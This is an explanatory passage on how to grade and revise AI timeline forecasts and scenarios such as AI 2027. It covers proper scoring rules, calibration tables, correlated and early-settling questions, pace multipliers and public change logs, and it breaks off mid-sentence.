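Newspapers reported in early 2026 that AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the articles wrongly compared the old mode with new medians or with a model's output. Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years when measured from the middle of 2027, but his median had moved by about two and a half. Readers remember a year in a title more easily than a footnote, and the group concedes that it had not reported its old medians prominently.

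Dates and speeds within one story can also be different kinds of estimate. The authors called the pace of progress *during* 2027 roughly their median guess, but thought it could be up to five times slower or faster. A whole story can't be a median, because there is no way to rank stories from lowest to highest. Kokotajlo nevertheless published a copy of his 2021 post under the title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. His median for AGI at the time was 2029, but in his unfinished draft AI had already taken over by 2027.

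### Scenarios that change events

Publishing a scenario can change whether it comes true. By AI Futures Project's count, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks. Congressional staff and researchers from leading AI companies have taken part in its tabletop exercises. As with Iklé's population warning, the theft of OpenBrain's model may never happen if companies read about it and improve their security. But if officials conclude that a race with China is inevitable, they may help start one. Sarma and colleagues discuss this problem as a limitation of AI forecasting. It may be worse for stories, because they contain specific moves that readers can copy or prevent.

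The authors reply that their goal was accuracy. They also added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and state that neither ending is a recommendation. Their reply explains their intentions but not the effect on readers, which is hard to measure. Before publishing, authors can record which predictions they expect readers to act on. Otherwise they could later claim to have prevented every predicted disaster that didn't happen.

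### Several scenarios without probabilities

Governments usually publish a set of contrasting scenarios, which avoids presenting one story as the future. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, updates a set the office first developed in 2023. For the original set, the office chose five important uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Removing those that made no sense left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty.

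| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain sectors and roles |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Widespread losses |
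| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses |

The office gives no probabilities and says the scenarios are not predictions. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each future. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios that range from stalled to accelerated progress. CFG chose the five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* partly to be diverse and thought-provoking, so a reader should not assume that each has a 20% chance.

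*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, so strategists should test their plans against several futures. This works well if one plan does best in all of them, but otherwise strategists will find it hard to avoid using probabilities. Suppose a retraining program costs a labor ministry $1 billion and saves $5 billion if job losses are widespread, but nothing if they aren't. The program is worth its cost only if the chance of widespread losses is above 20%. The ministry doesn't need an exact probability, but it does have to judge whether the chance is above 20%.

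A single dated story is easier to check because a reader can compare each claim with what happened. But nobody can check whether the story as a whole had an 11% or a 1% chance, or whether the ending that didn't happen was ever plausible.

The main test of a set of scenarios is whether the real outcome falls within the range they cover. In its five scenarios for 2030, the Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used. It acknowledges that very capable AI could exist alongside low adoption, but none of the scenarios covers that outcome. Such a miss would be informative, as it was when Shell's 1971 scenarios all mistimed the oil crisis. But the office expects the real future to combine elements of every scenario, so almost any outcome within the range would count as a success.

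These documents still include some forecasts. The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the office evidently considers this part of the scenario unlikely. Stating a probability would have let readers check that judgment.

### Making a scenario checkable

The author should first mark which sentences are predictions. In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30% in 2026 and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. A reader can't tell whether the protest is a forecast or just a detail to make the story vivid. The author can keep the story readable by numbering the predictions and putting the resolution criteria in an appendix. If the main company is fictional, the criteria also need a rule for which real company stands for it, such as the one with the highest revenue from AI.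 Otherwise a grader could choose whichever company fits the predictions best.

Each prediction then needs a probability, and the author has to say whether that probability assumes the earlier chapters came true. Suppose fast progress in 2027 has a 70% chance, and large protests in 2028 have an 80% chance if the fast progress happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. By the same rule as in a conditional tree, the overall chance of large protests is 65%.

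A grader who used the 80% figure regardless of what happened in 2027 would be scoring a forecast the author never made. For the most important dates, the author should give the median and a range on the first page, next to the year the story is set in.

Finally, the author should name signs that would show events are following another branch. In *AI 2027*, AI makes research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and four times as fast by March 2027. *AI 2027* could have said that a speed-up still below 1.5 at the end of 2026 would mean events were most of a year behind the scenario. Companies keep most of the data on this speed-up private, so naming a public sign as well would help.

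A useful sign has to differ between the branches. A labor ministry could use figures on clerical hiring and new kinds of jobs to tell whether it was in Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy, provided it chose the threshold and the date before it saw the numbers. Benchmarks would not help, because AI is equally capable in both branches.

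## Scoring probability forecasts

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number, which a grader can average over many questions. The choice of rule matters because forecasters who know how they will be graded may adjust their answers.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. The most obvious rule, the gap between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), is not proper. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a set of training slides for weather forecasters, shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 40% chance. If they say 40%, the expected gap is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If they say 0%, it is only 0.40, so they do better by calling the event impossible.

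### Three proper scores

The Brier score, used earlier to compare ways of averaging forecasts, squares the gap, so it is (p − y)² for a stated probability p and an outcome y. To prove that it is proper, let q be the probability the forecaster really believes. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if p = q.

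The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(probability given to what happened). It is also proper, and as with the Brier score, lower is better. The table compares forecasts of 2% and 10% for the same event.

| | Said 2% | Said 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Log score if it happens | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Log score if it doesn't | 0.02 | 0.11 |

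If the event happens, both forecasters get poor Brier scores, and the difference between the scores looks small. Their log scores differ by 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because one forecaster gave the event five times the probability the other did.

For a quantity or a date, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecaster's probability that a milestone arrives by date x. If it arrives on date y,

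CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain, this is the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by x?", added up over every possible x. For a forecast that names a single date, it is simply the size of the error.

Suppose the milestone arrives at the start of 2030. Someone who named the start of 2029 gets a score of one year. Someone who spread their probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031 gets 0.58 years, which is better. Spreading it evenly from 2027 to 2047 gives 4.1 years, so a forecaster can't get a good score just by being vague.

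If the milestone hasn't arrived by the scoring date, the grader can stop the integral there, because only the forecast up to that date can be checked. The log score for dates has a similar version, and *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) shows that it stays proper as long as the reason some outcomes are missing is unrelated to the outcomes themselves.

### Rare and important events

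The proof above shows that stating p when the real chance is q worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)². Saying 2% when the chance is 10% therefore worsens it as much as saying 58% when the chance is 50%. Under the log score, the first mistake worsens the expected score about 6.5 times as much as the second. Someone preparing for a rare disaster would probably prefer the log score, since the first mistake leads them to prepare for a fifth of the real risk.

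Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, consider an earthquake with a true chance of 0.1%. On average, calling the earthquake impossible gets a better Brier score than giving it any chance above 0.2%. A forecast of zero has an infinitely bad expected log score. They suggest the log score may be the right choice when officials use the forecasts to issue alarms. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favours the log score for rare events with serious consequences.

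The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely unlikely. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes him and describes a contest in forecasting solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its average log score was infinite. Giving zero probability just once to the outcome that occurs is enough to make the average infinite.

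One way to limit the log score's penalty is to tell all forecasters beforehand that they must answer between 0.1% and 99.9%. This is safer than accepting any forecast and treating probabilities below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating the score. *AlphaBet* (2026), which is about training language models to forecast, shows that the second method makes the log score improper. Saying zero then gives the same score as saying 0.1% if the event happens, and a slightly better score if it doesn't. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by saying zero.

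With that limit, the log score is the better choice for rare, important events, but no score can make up for having too few of them. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 map cells, one of 0.1% and the other a third as high. The higher forecast wins their test only if earthquakes occur in more than 12 cells, and the lower one wins only if they occur in fewer than two. If the higher forecast were exactly right, earthquakes would occur in about ten cells, and the test would usually be inconclusive.

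### Reading a calibration table

An average score doesn't show what a forecaster is doing wrong. To find out, a grader can group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave and count how many of the events in each group happened. The table shows the results for 100 invented questions.

| Forecast | Questions | Happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
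| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

This forecaster's probabilities are too high in all four groups. The 60% group looks worst, but it has only 20 questions. If 60% were right and the questions were independent, there would still be about a 6% chance of eight or fewer events happening. The consistent direction of the errors is more persuasive than the error in any one group.

The average Brier score here is 0.144, and a grader can split it into three parts:

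Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecast and the share that happened, weighted by the number of questions. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.013.

Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of 30%, and here it equals 0.079. A larger value is better, so the formula subtracts it.

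Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share b of the events happened, uncertainty is b(1 − b), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It is largest when half the events happen, which is one reason scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly.

Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, but their forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely. Our forecaster was miscalibrated but scored much better, at 0.144. Correcting the miscalibration completely would improve that score only to 0.131, so they would gain more by getting better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

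### Questions that move together

A forecaster may have only a few dozen questions about AI in 2030, and many of the answers will depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose there are twenty questions, each about whether a benchmark score will pass some threshold, and that fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, each threshold has a 95% chance of being passed, and if it is slow, each has a 5% chance.

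The right forecast for each of the 20 questions is 50%. But about 19 of the answers will be "yes" if progress is fast, and only about one will be "yes" if it is slow. In both cases, a forecaster who correctly answered 50% each time will look badly calibrated in a calibration table.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent questions that would provide as much information. If n questions have outcomes with an average correlation of ρ, it is

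n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This follows from the formula used earlier for experts who share errors. The correlation in this example is 0.81, so the twenty questions are worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.81), or about 1.2 independent ones. Even a thousand such questions would be worth no more than 1.24.

Suppose an optimist gives every question 80% and a pessimist gives every question 20%. If progress is fast, the optimist's average Brier score will be about 0.07 and the pessimist's about 0.61. The optimist's large lead over the twenty questions comes from being right about only one thing, the pace of progress. Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' scores, and declaring no winner if it includes zero. Their interval assumes independent cases, so it would be about four times too narrow for these twenty questions, whose outcomes are correlated.

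Adding questions with different causes helps much more than adding more benchmarks. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.1, twenty questions give about as much information as seven independent ones. For AI, a grader could include questions about laws, public opinion and how quickly firms reorganize, though fast AI progress would affect these too. One set of outcomes is too little to measure the correlation well, so the grader should try several plausible values.

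It also helps to ask how many of the twenty thresholds AI will pass. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that adding up log scores amounts to scoring the probability of the whole set of outcomes only if the events are independent. If two forecasters both give each threshold a 50% chance, one who treats the thresholds as independent would put the chance of at least 19 passes at about 1 in 50,000, while one who understands their common cause would put it at about 37%. Both would get the same scores on the separate questions, so only their forecasts of the total can show who understood the situation better.

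### Questions that settle early

A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can settle as "yes" in 2027, but it usually can't settle as "no" until the deadline. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 such events a 30% chance, spread evenly over the five years. By the end of 2027, about 12 will have happened. Every settled question will be a "yes", so the 30% forecasts will appear to have been far too low.

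Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had settled on Metaculus by August 2024. Including the only 35 with deadlines after that date raised the share of events that happened, at a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. A set of five-year questions graded after two years would have a much larger bias, because none of the deadlines would have passed.

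The remedy is to leave out questions whose deadlines haven't passed, even those already settled. This discards real results, so Lehmann recommends asking forecasters at the start for a probability for each period. In the example with 100 events, the forecaster would have given each a 12% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and a grader could compare that with the 12 that happened by then.

Reviewers can create a similar bias by choosing cases after the outcomes are known. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even sorting forecasts by outcome distorts the evaluation. If a reviewer checks only who expected the AI breakthroughs that happened, the people who always expect breakthroughs will score best.

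Early settlement may also change what forecasters say. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that someone who predicts an event can be proved right as soon as it happens, while someone who doubts it has to wait for the deadline. Forecasters who prefer earlier rewards therefore have a reason to overstate the event's probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance of happening early and a 10% chance of happening late, and values an early reward 25% more than a late one. Under the Brier score, their best answer is 33%, not 30%.

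Hoga and Lehmann tested this on 202 Metaculus forecasters. When the forecasters gave a 25% chance to events with a fixed date, such as elections, 23.2% of the events happened. When they gave the same chance to events that could happen at any time before a deadline, 17.1% happened. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each person's forecasts for the two kinds of event and adjusted for topic.

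The reason may be that people expect too much to change, rather than that they are impatient. This would matter most for events with no fixed date. It would also make forecasts too low when a question asks whether something will *not* happen. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts do tend to be too low on such questions, but they think a cognitive bias is unlikely to produce this pattern. Most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, so the size of the effect over five years is unknown.

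It is sensible to give all rewards on one fixed date. Organizers should also be careful when adjusting scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) finds that multiplying a Brier score by a forecaster's participation rate makes the score improper and encourages forecasters to give high early forecasts on questions that might settle soon.

Counting early settlements makes forecasts look too low, while impatience or expecting too much change makes them too high. These biases can offset each other, so a grader who ignores both could conclude that biased forecasts are well calibrated.

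### Comparing with a baseline

A Brier score means little until the grader compares it with the score of a baseline forecast on the same questions. Suppose only 2% of the events in a set happen. A forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0.02, which is much lower than the 0.144 in the calibration table but slightly worse than the 0.0196 they would have scored by saying 2% every time.

The *skill score* expresses the comparison as a fraction:

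skill = (baseline's score − forecaster's score) / (baseline's score − perfect score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. A perfect Brier score is 0, so the formula becomes 1 − forecaster's score / baseline's score. The forecaster in the calibration table has a skill of 1 − 0.144/0.21, or 31%, compared with always saying 30%.

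That baseline is a little unfair, because nobody knew beforehand that 30% of the events would happen. A fair baseline uses only information available on the day of the forecast, and the grader should record it that day. For a benchmark question, a baseline of "no change" is too easy to beat when AI is improving quickly. Extending the trend gives a harder baseline, and even the median forecast in the 2022 persuasion tournament didn't clearly beat it.

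Gneiting and Raftery warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. On a single question with a baseline of 10%, the baseline's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing a forecaster's score by the baseline's therefore makes an error of the same size count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the chance is 30% would maximize their expected skill score by forecasting about 0.5%. With the Brier score, the problem fades as the number of independent questions grows, but multi-year forecasters rarely have many. Organizers should therefore reward forecasters according to the original score and calculate the skill score only for readers.

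### What a hit rate leaves out

Many published predictions have no probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Counting each partly right prediction as half a hit raises the hit rate to 57%. The report is unusually open in publishing the original wording and a reason for every grade, but this doesn't show how skilled its authors are.

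Getting 33 predictions right would be remarkable if each had a 20% chance of coming true, because we would expect about 14 hits, but disappointing if each had a 60% chance, because we would expect 41. The paper says that most of its predictions concern events with low base rates, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. This is reasonable, but the paper doesn't estimate those base rates.

Outside forecasts are available for one year. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) collected forecasts from 31 people, with a median of about four. The State of AI Report later graded eight predictions and counted five as correct. The forecasters evidently gave these predictions roughly even odds, so five correct is a good but unremarkable result. They may also have allowed for generous self-grading, and one edition is little evidence about the others.

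The hit rate also depends heavily on how partials are counted. Counting all 13 as hits would raise it from 48% to 67%. For the ten predictions made in 2025, which had two hits and five partials, the same change would raise it from 20% to 70%. One partial was a prediction that opposition to data centers would become a campaign issue in the United States and affect the 2026 election results. State of AI Report gives partial credit because the first half came true. Under ordinary resolution criteria, a prediction that two things will both happen is false if only one does.

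The authors find that their misses are more often about timing than direction. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. A miss was the right grade for a one-year prediction, but that grade doesn't distinguish an event that came three years late from one that never came. If they had given a probability for each year, a grader could have used the CRPS to distinguish the two.

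## Grading a scenario partway and revising it

Most of the claims in a scenario like *AI 2027* have no probabilities, so a grader can't give them a Brier score or a log score. The grader can still check which claims came true and whether events are ahead of or behind the scenario's timeline. Checking partway through gives the authors time to correct their later dates.

### Turning a story into claims

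The grader first splits the text into statements that can be right or wrong separately. *AI 2027* includes a passage about 2025 in which AI agents take instructions through Slack or Teams (workplace messaging programs) and make large changes to code on their own. AI Futures Project graded the passage as fairly accurate, but didn't think people had used agents much through Slack or Teams. With separate grades, the statement about Slack and Teams would have counted as a miss.

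The grader should also write the rubric before looking at what happened. *AI 2027* predicted that developers would "frequently" update their models. The group counted this as right, partly because companies were releasing models more often. A reader who had expected retraining every day or week gave it a B or B-minus. Both readings are reasonable, and a definition written in April 2025 would have established which one to use. The group also says that some of its claims were already true on publication day. The rubric should set such claims aside, because they raise the hit rate without showing foresight.

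Several people should then grade the claims without seeing one another's answers. Suppose two graders each mark 70% of 40 claims as right, and they agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%. If they had handed out the same grades at random, they would still have agreed on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When kappa is 0.52, the hit rate depends a good deal on who did the grading, so the graders should publish kappa with the hit rate.

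### The pace multiplier

For predictions with numbers, AI Futures Project estimates a *pace multiplier*, which is how fast reality moves relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 is on schedule and 0.5 is half as fast. If reality has already reached the predicted value, the simplest calculation is

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, and the group recorded that valuation for OpenAI in October. The increase took about six months instead of about two, so progress was roughly 0.33 times the scenario's pace. If "June" means the end of June, the figure is nearly 0.5. A private company's valuation changes in jumps, when investors buy shares, so a grader working in September might have found no progress.

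If the outcome falls short of the predicted value, the grader can calculate how much of the predicted change has happened. *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It rose 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.2 times the predicted pace. Some of the shortfall may be due to faulty tests that OpenAI later found in the benchmark.

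### How the grader's choices change the result

The group estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The 15 separate predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group first combined them within categories, which gave overall figures between 58% and 66%. The seven predictions about computing power were mostly on pace. If they averaged 90%, the other eight averaged about 62%.

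Giving computing power less weight is reasonable, and it made the scenario look less accurate, so the choice wasn't self-serving. But someone else could have weighted the same data differently and reported 84%, so the rubric should include the weights too.

Averaging paces also understates the delay. Suppose a scenario allows 12 months for each of two events, and one happens at a pace of 1 and the other at 0.5. The average pace is 0.75, which implies a wait of 16 months. The actual waits are 12 and 24 months, which average 18.

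The grade for task horizons depends on which curve the grader treats as the prediction. METR's 80% task horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a curve from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which the group had drawn wrongly. A grade for the published forecast should use the published curve, because readers saw that one. The model's curve is more useful for checking whether the reasoning was sound. However, the group picked it as a central curve from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and curves of different shapes can reach the same date.

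In July 2026 the group added a note putting the overall pace at about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the list of predictions had also changed. The group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which were far behind, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It had also begun estimating AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Because the group didn't also regrade the old list, the totals alone don't show how much of the increase came from faster progress.

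The largest numerical miss in August was public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey the group had chosen showed no increase. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more salient than a year earlier. Perhaps it should have, but almost any miss can be explained away like this, so it is safer to count the miss and add the better measure to the next round. The group also counted most of the mid-2026 chapter as a miss, because it had seen no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects as the story describes.

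### The measure that changed most

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that in the February grading, the speed-up AI gives to research on algorithms was at only 17% of the predicted level. It objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. Someone from the *AI 2027* side replied that AI companies' revenue had since moved ahead of the scenario's forecast. The objection is still strong, because in the scenario AI research accelerates only once AI does much of the work. Part of the gap in the research speed-up arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

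New evidence came in November 2026, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR estimated the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

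Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the same figure of 1.7 and calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In November 2026, about 19 months after the scenario was published, AI's contribution was at a level the scenario reaches after 24 months, so the pace on this measure is about 1.25 times the scenario's.

This is a single measure rather than a new grade for the whole scenario. It also differs from the measure that was at 17%, which covered only research on algorithms rather than progress overall. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

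### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, the group stretches the scenario's whole timetable from the day of publication:

new date = publication + (scenario's date − publication) / pace.

*AI 2027* was published a quarter of the way through 2025. Its takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, lasts from the start of 2027 to the end. If events move at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, takeoff starts at 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65 = 2027.9 and ends at 2025.25 + 2.75/0.65 = 2029.5. The table applies the same formula to other grades from the project.

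| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as written) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 0.75 (mean of single predictions) | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.65 (headline) | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.58 (lowest by category) | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |

The method of averaging alone moves the end of takeoff by about a year and a half.

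The formula also assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful. The group expected spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years. When it used the AI Futures Model to account for this, its takeoff estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI's help with research, by contrast, speeds up the pace, and METR's findings suggest that this help arrived sooner than the group had expected.

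Lateness may not grow in proportion to time, either. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside grader, found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and estimated that reality was about a month behind. If the delay stays at one month, events the story places in January 2027 will happen in February. If four months of the story took five months in reality, and events continue at that 0.8 pace, the same events will happen around June. Results from the first few months aren't enough to tell which is right.

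### Two older forecasts

The period covered by Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is nearly over. In 2026 he went through it with the journalist Clara Collier, who called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". As an illustration, the table gives six of its claims a strict grade and a generous one. The strict grade requires the right event, year and cause, while the generous one requires only something similar.

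| Claim in the 2021 story | What happened | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2025, developers get better results by letting models run longer | They did | Hit | Hit |
| Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026 | They did | Hit | Hit |
| The United States and China fight over chips in 2024 | The fight began in 2022 | Miss | Hit |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | New factories were late and the shortage worsened | Miss | Miss |
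| Developers build assistants by training models on games | They used coding, mathematics and web research | Miss | Partly right |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet by 2026 | Some people moved to separate platforms, but not because of AI | Miss | Partly right |

The strict rubric gives two hits out of six, and the generous one gives four if each partly right claim counts as half. Choosing different claims would change both totals.

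The interview, as Collier published it, also shows how claims can go without a reliable grade. Kokotajlo said he had basically missed on propaganda, then added that it might be as widespread as he had predicted without anyone noticing. If nobody can observe the outcome, the right grade is "can't tell". The story also predicted that an AI would write most of at least one popular post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The two of them decided from memory that this hadn't happened, although somebody could have tried to check.

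Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Several people have graded it separately. After one year, Nathan Delisle checked its figures for growth in computing power and improvement in algorithms, and found them roughly supported. Together, those figures imply that effective compute grows about tenfold each year. Jamie Harris evaluated the essay's claims more broadly in March 2026.

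In mid-2026, a third reviewer judged three of eight major predictions on track, one wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. Investment in AI had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. The prediction of AGI by 2027 was still open. The prediction judged wrong was that models anyone can download would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. The reviewer estimated that the best downloadable models were only three to six months behind.

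That verdict depends on how broadly one reads the claim. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, he was right. The grader read it more broadly because the essay's policy advice depends on that reading, and promised to reconsider the grade if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Stating such a condition makes it harder to defend a grade out of habit.

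The three evaluations are not fully independent, because the third grader used the first two as evidence. An AI model also did much of that grader's research and drafting. Agreement among all three on a point may therefore be a single judgment repeated.

### Who should grade

Authors who grade their own forecasts know what they meant by an ambiguous sentence, but they also want to have been right. The *AI 2027* team graded most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on pace. Scott Alexander, a co-author, introduced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten and described Kokotajlo's 2021 story as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". That description may be fair, but it shouldn't count as an independent grade, because he was presenting the old story as a reason to take the new one seriously.

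Admissions of error can also be biased. Todd openly admitted that his own forecasts had been too low, but this also supported his article's argument that almost everyone had underestimated AI.

A practical arrangement is for the authors to explain what each claim means before the outcome is known, and for outsiders to grade the claims. At least one of the outsiders should have expected the scenario to be wrong. If the authors disagree with a grade, they can publish their own next to it.

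### Revising in public

After a scenario is graded, its authors will usually want to change their dates. They should leave the old version where readers can find it and publish the new one with its date and the reasons for the change. AI Futures Project did this on the *AI 2027* website, where it kept the original text and added a note, marked November 22, 2025, explaining that 2027 was a mode and not a median.

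The group's dates moved later in 2025, by about two and a half years in Kokotajlo's case, and earlier in 2026. A change log for his forecasts since then might look like this:

| Forecast published | Milestone | Median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in task horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Forecasts from coding uplift and revenue |
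| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, previously the end of 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April change is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August median is from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's, so a log should include the forecaster's name. It should also include how much each reason changed the forecast. For example, Kokotajlo moved his August date only one month earlier because of the *AI 2027* grading.

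The last row uses a different milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which is a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a harder milestone than automating coding, so comparing the last two medians directly doesn't show how far the forecast moved. Keeping at least one milestone the same in every version avoids this problem.

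Each version should also state its main forecast in a sentence that people can repeat without distorting it. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that the February grading had pushed the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. The grading contains no such range. It gives Kokotajlo's median of 2029 and Lifland's of the early 2030s, but these are for full coding automation. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the prediction for superintelligence was now 2034, without saying how likely the group considered earlier dates.

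There is nothing wrong with a revision that reverses an earlier one. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so the direction of the next revision ought to be unpredictable. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly. The three revisions in 2026 all went the same way, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

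Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people reacted too slowly. He argues that AI companies had already described their internal progress, so forecasters should have made a large part of the November change months earlier. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

A surprise should also change how much a forecaster trusts their model. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report. Suppose a reader had been 80% confident in that model, and had given the other 20% to a view on which such a speed-up had a 40% chance. If the speed-up is real, confidence in the model should fall to

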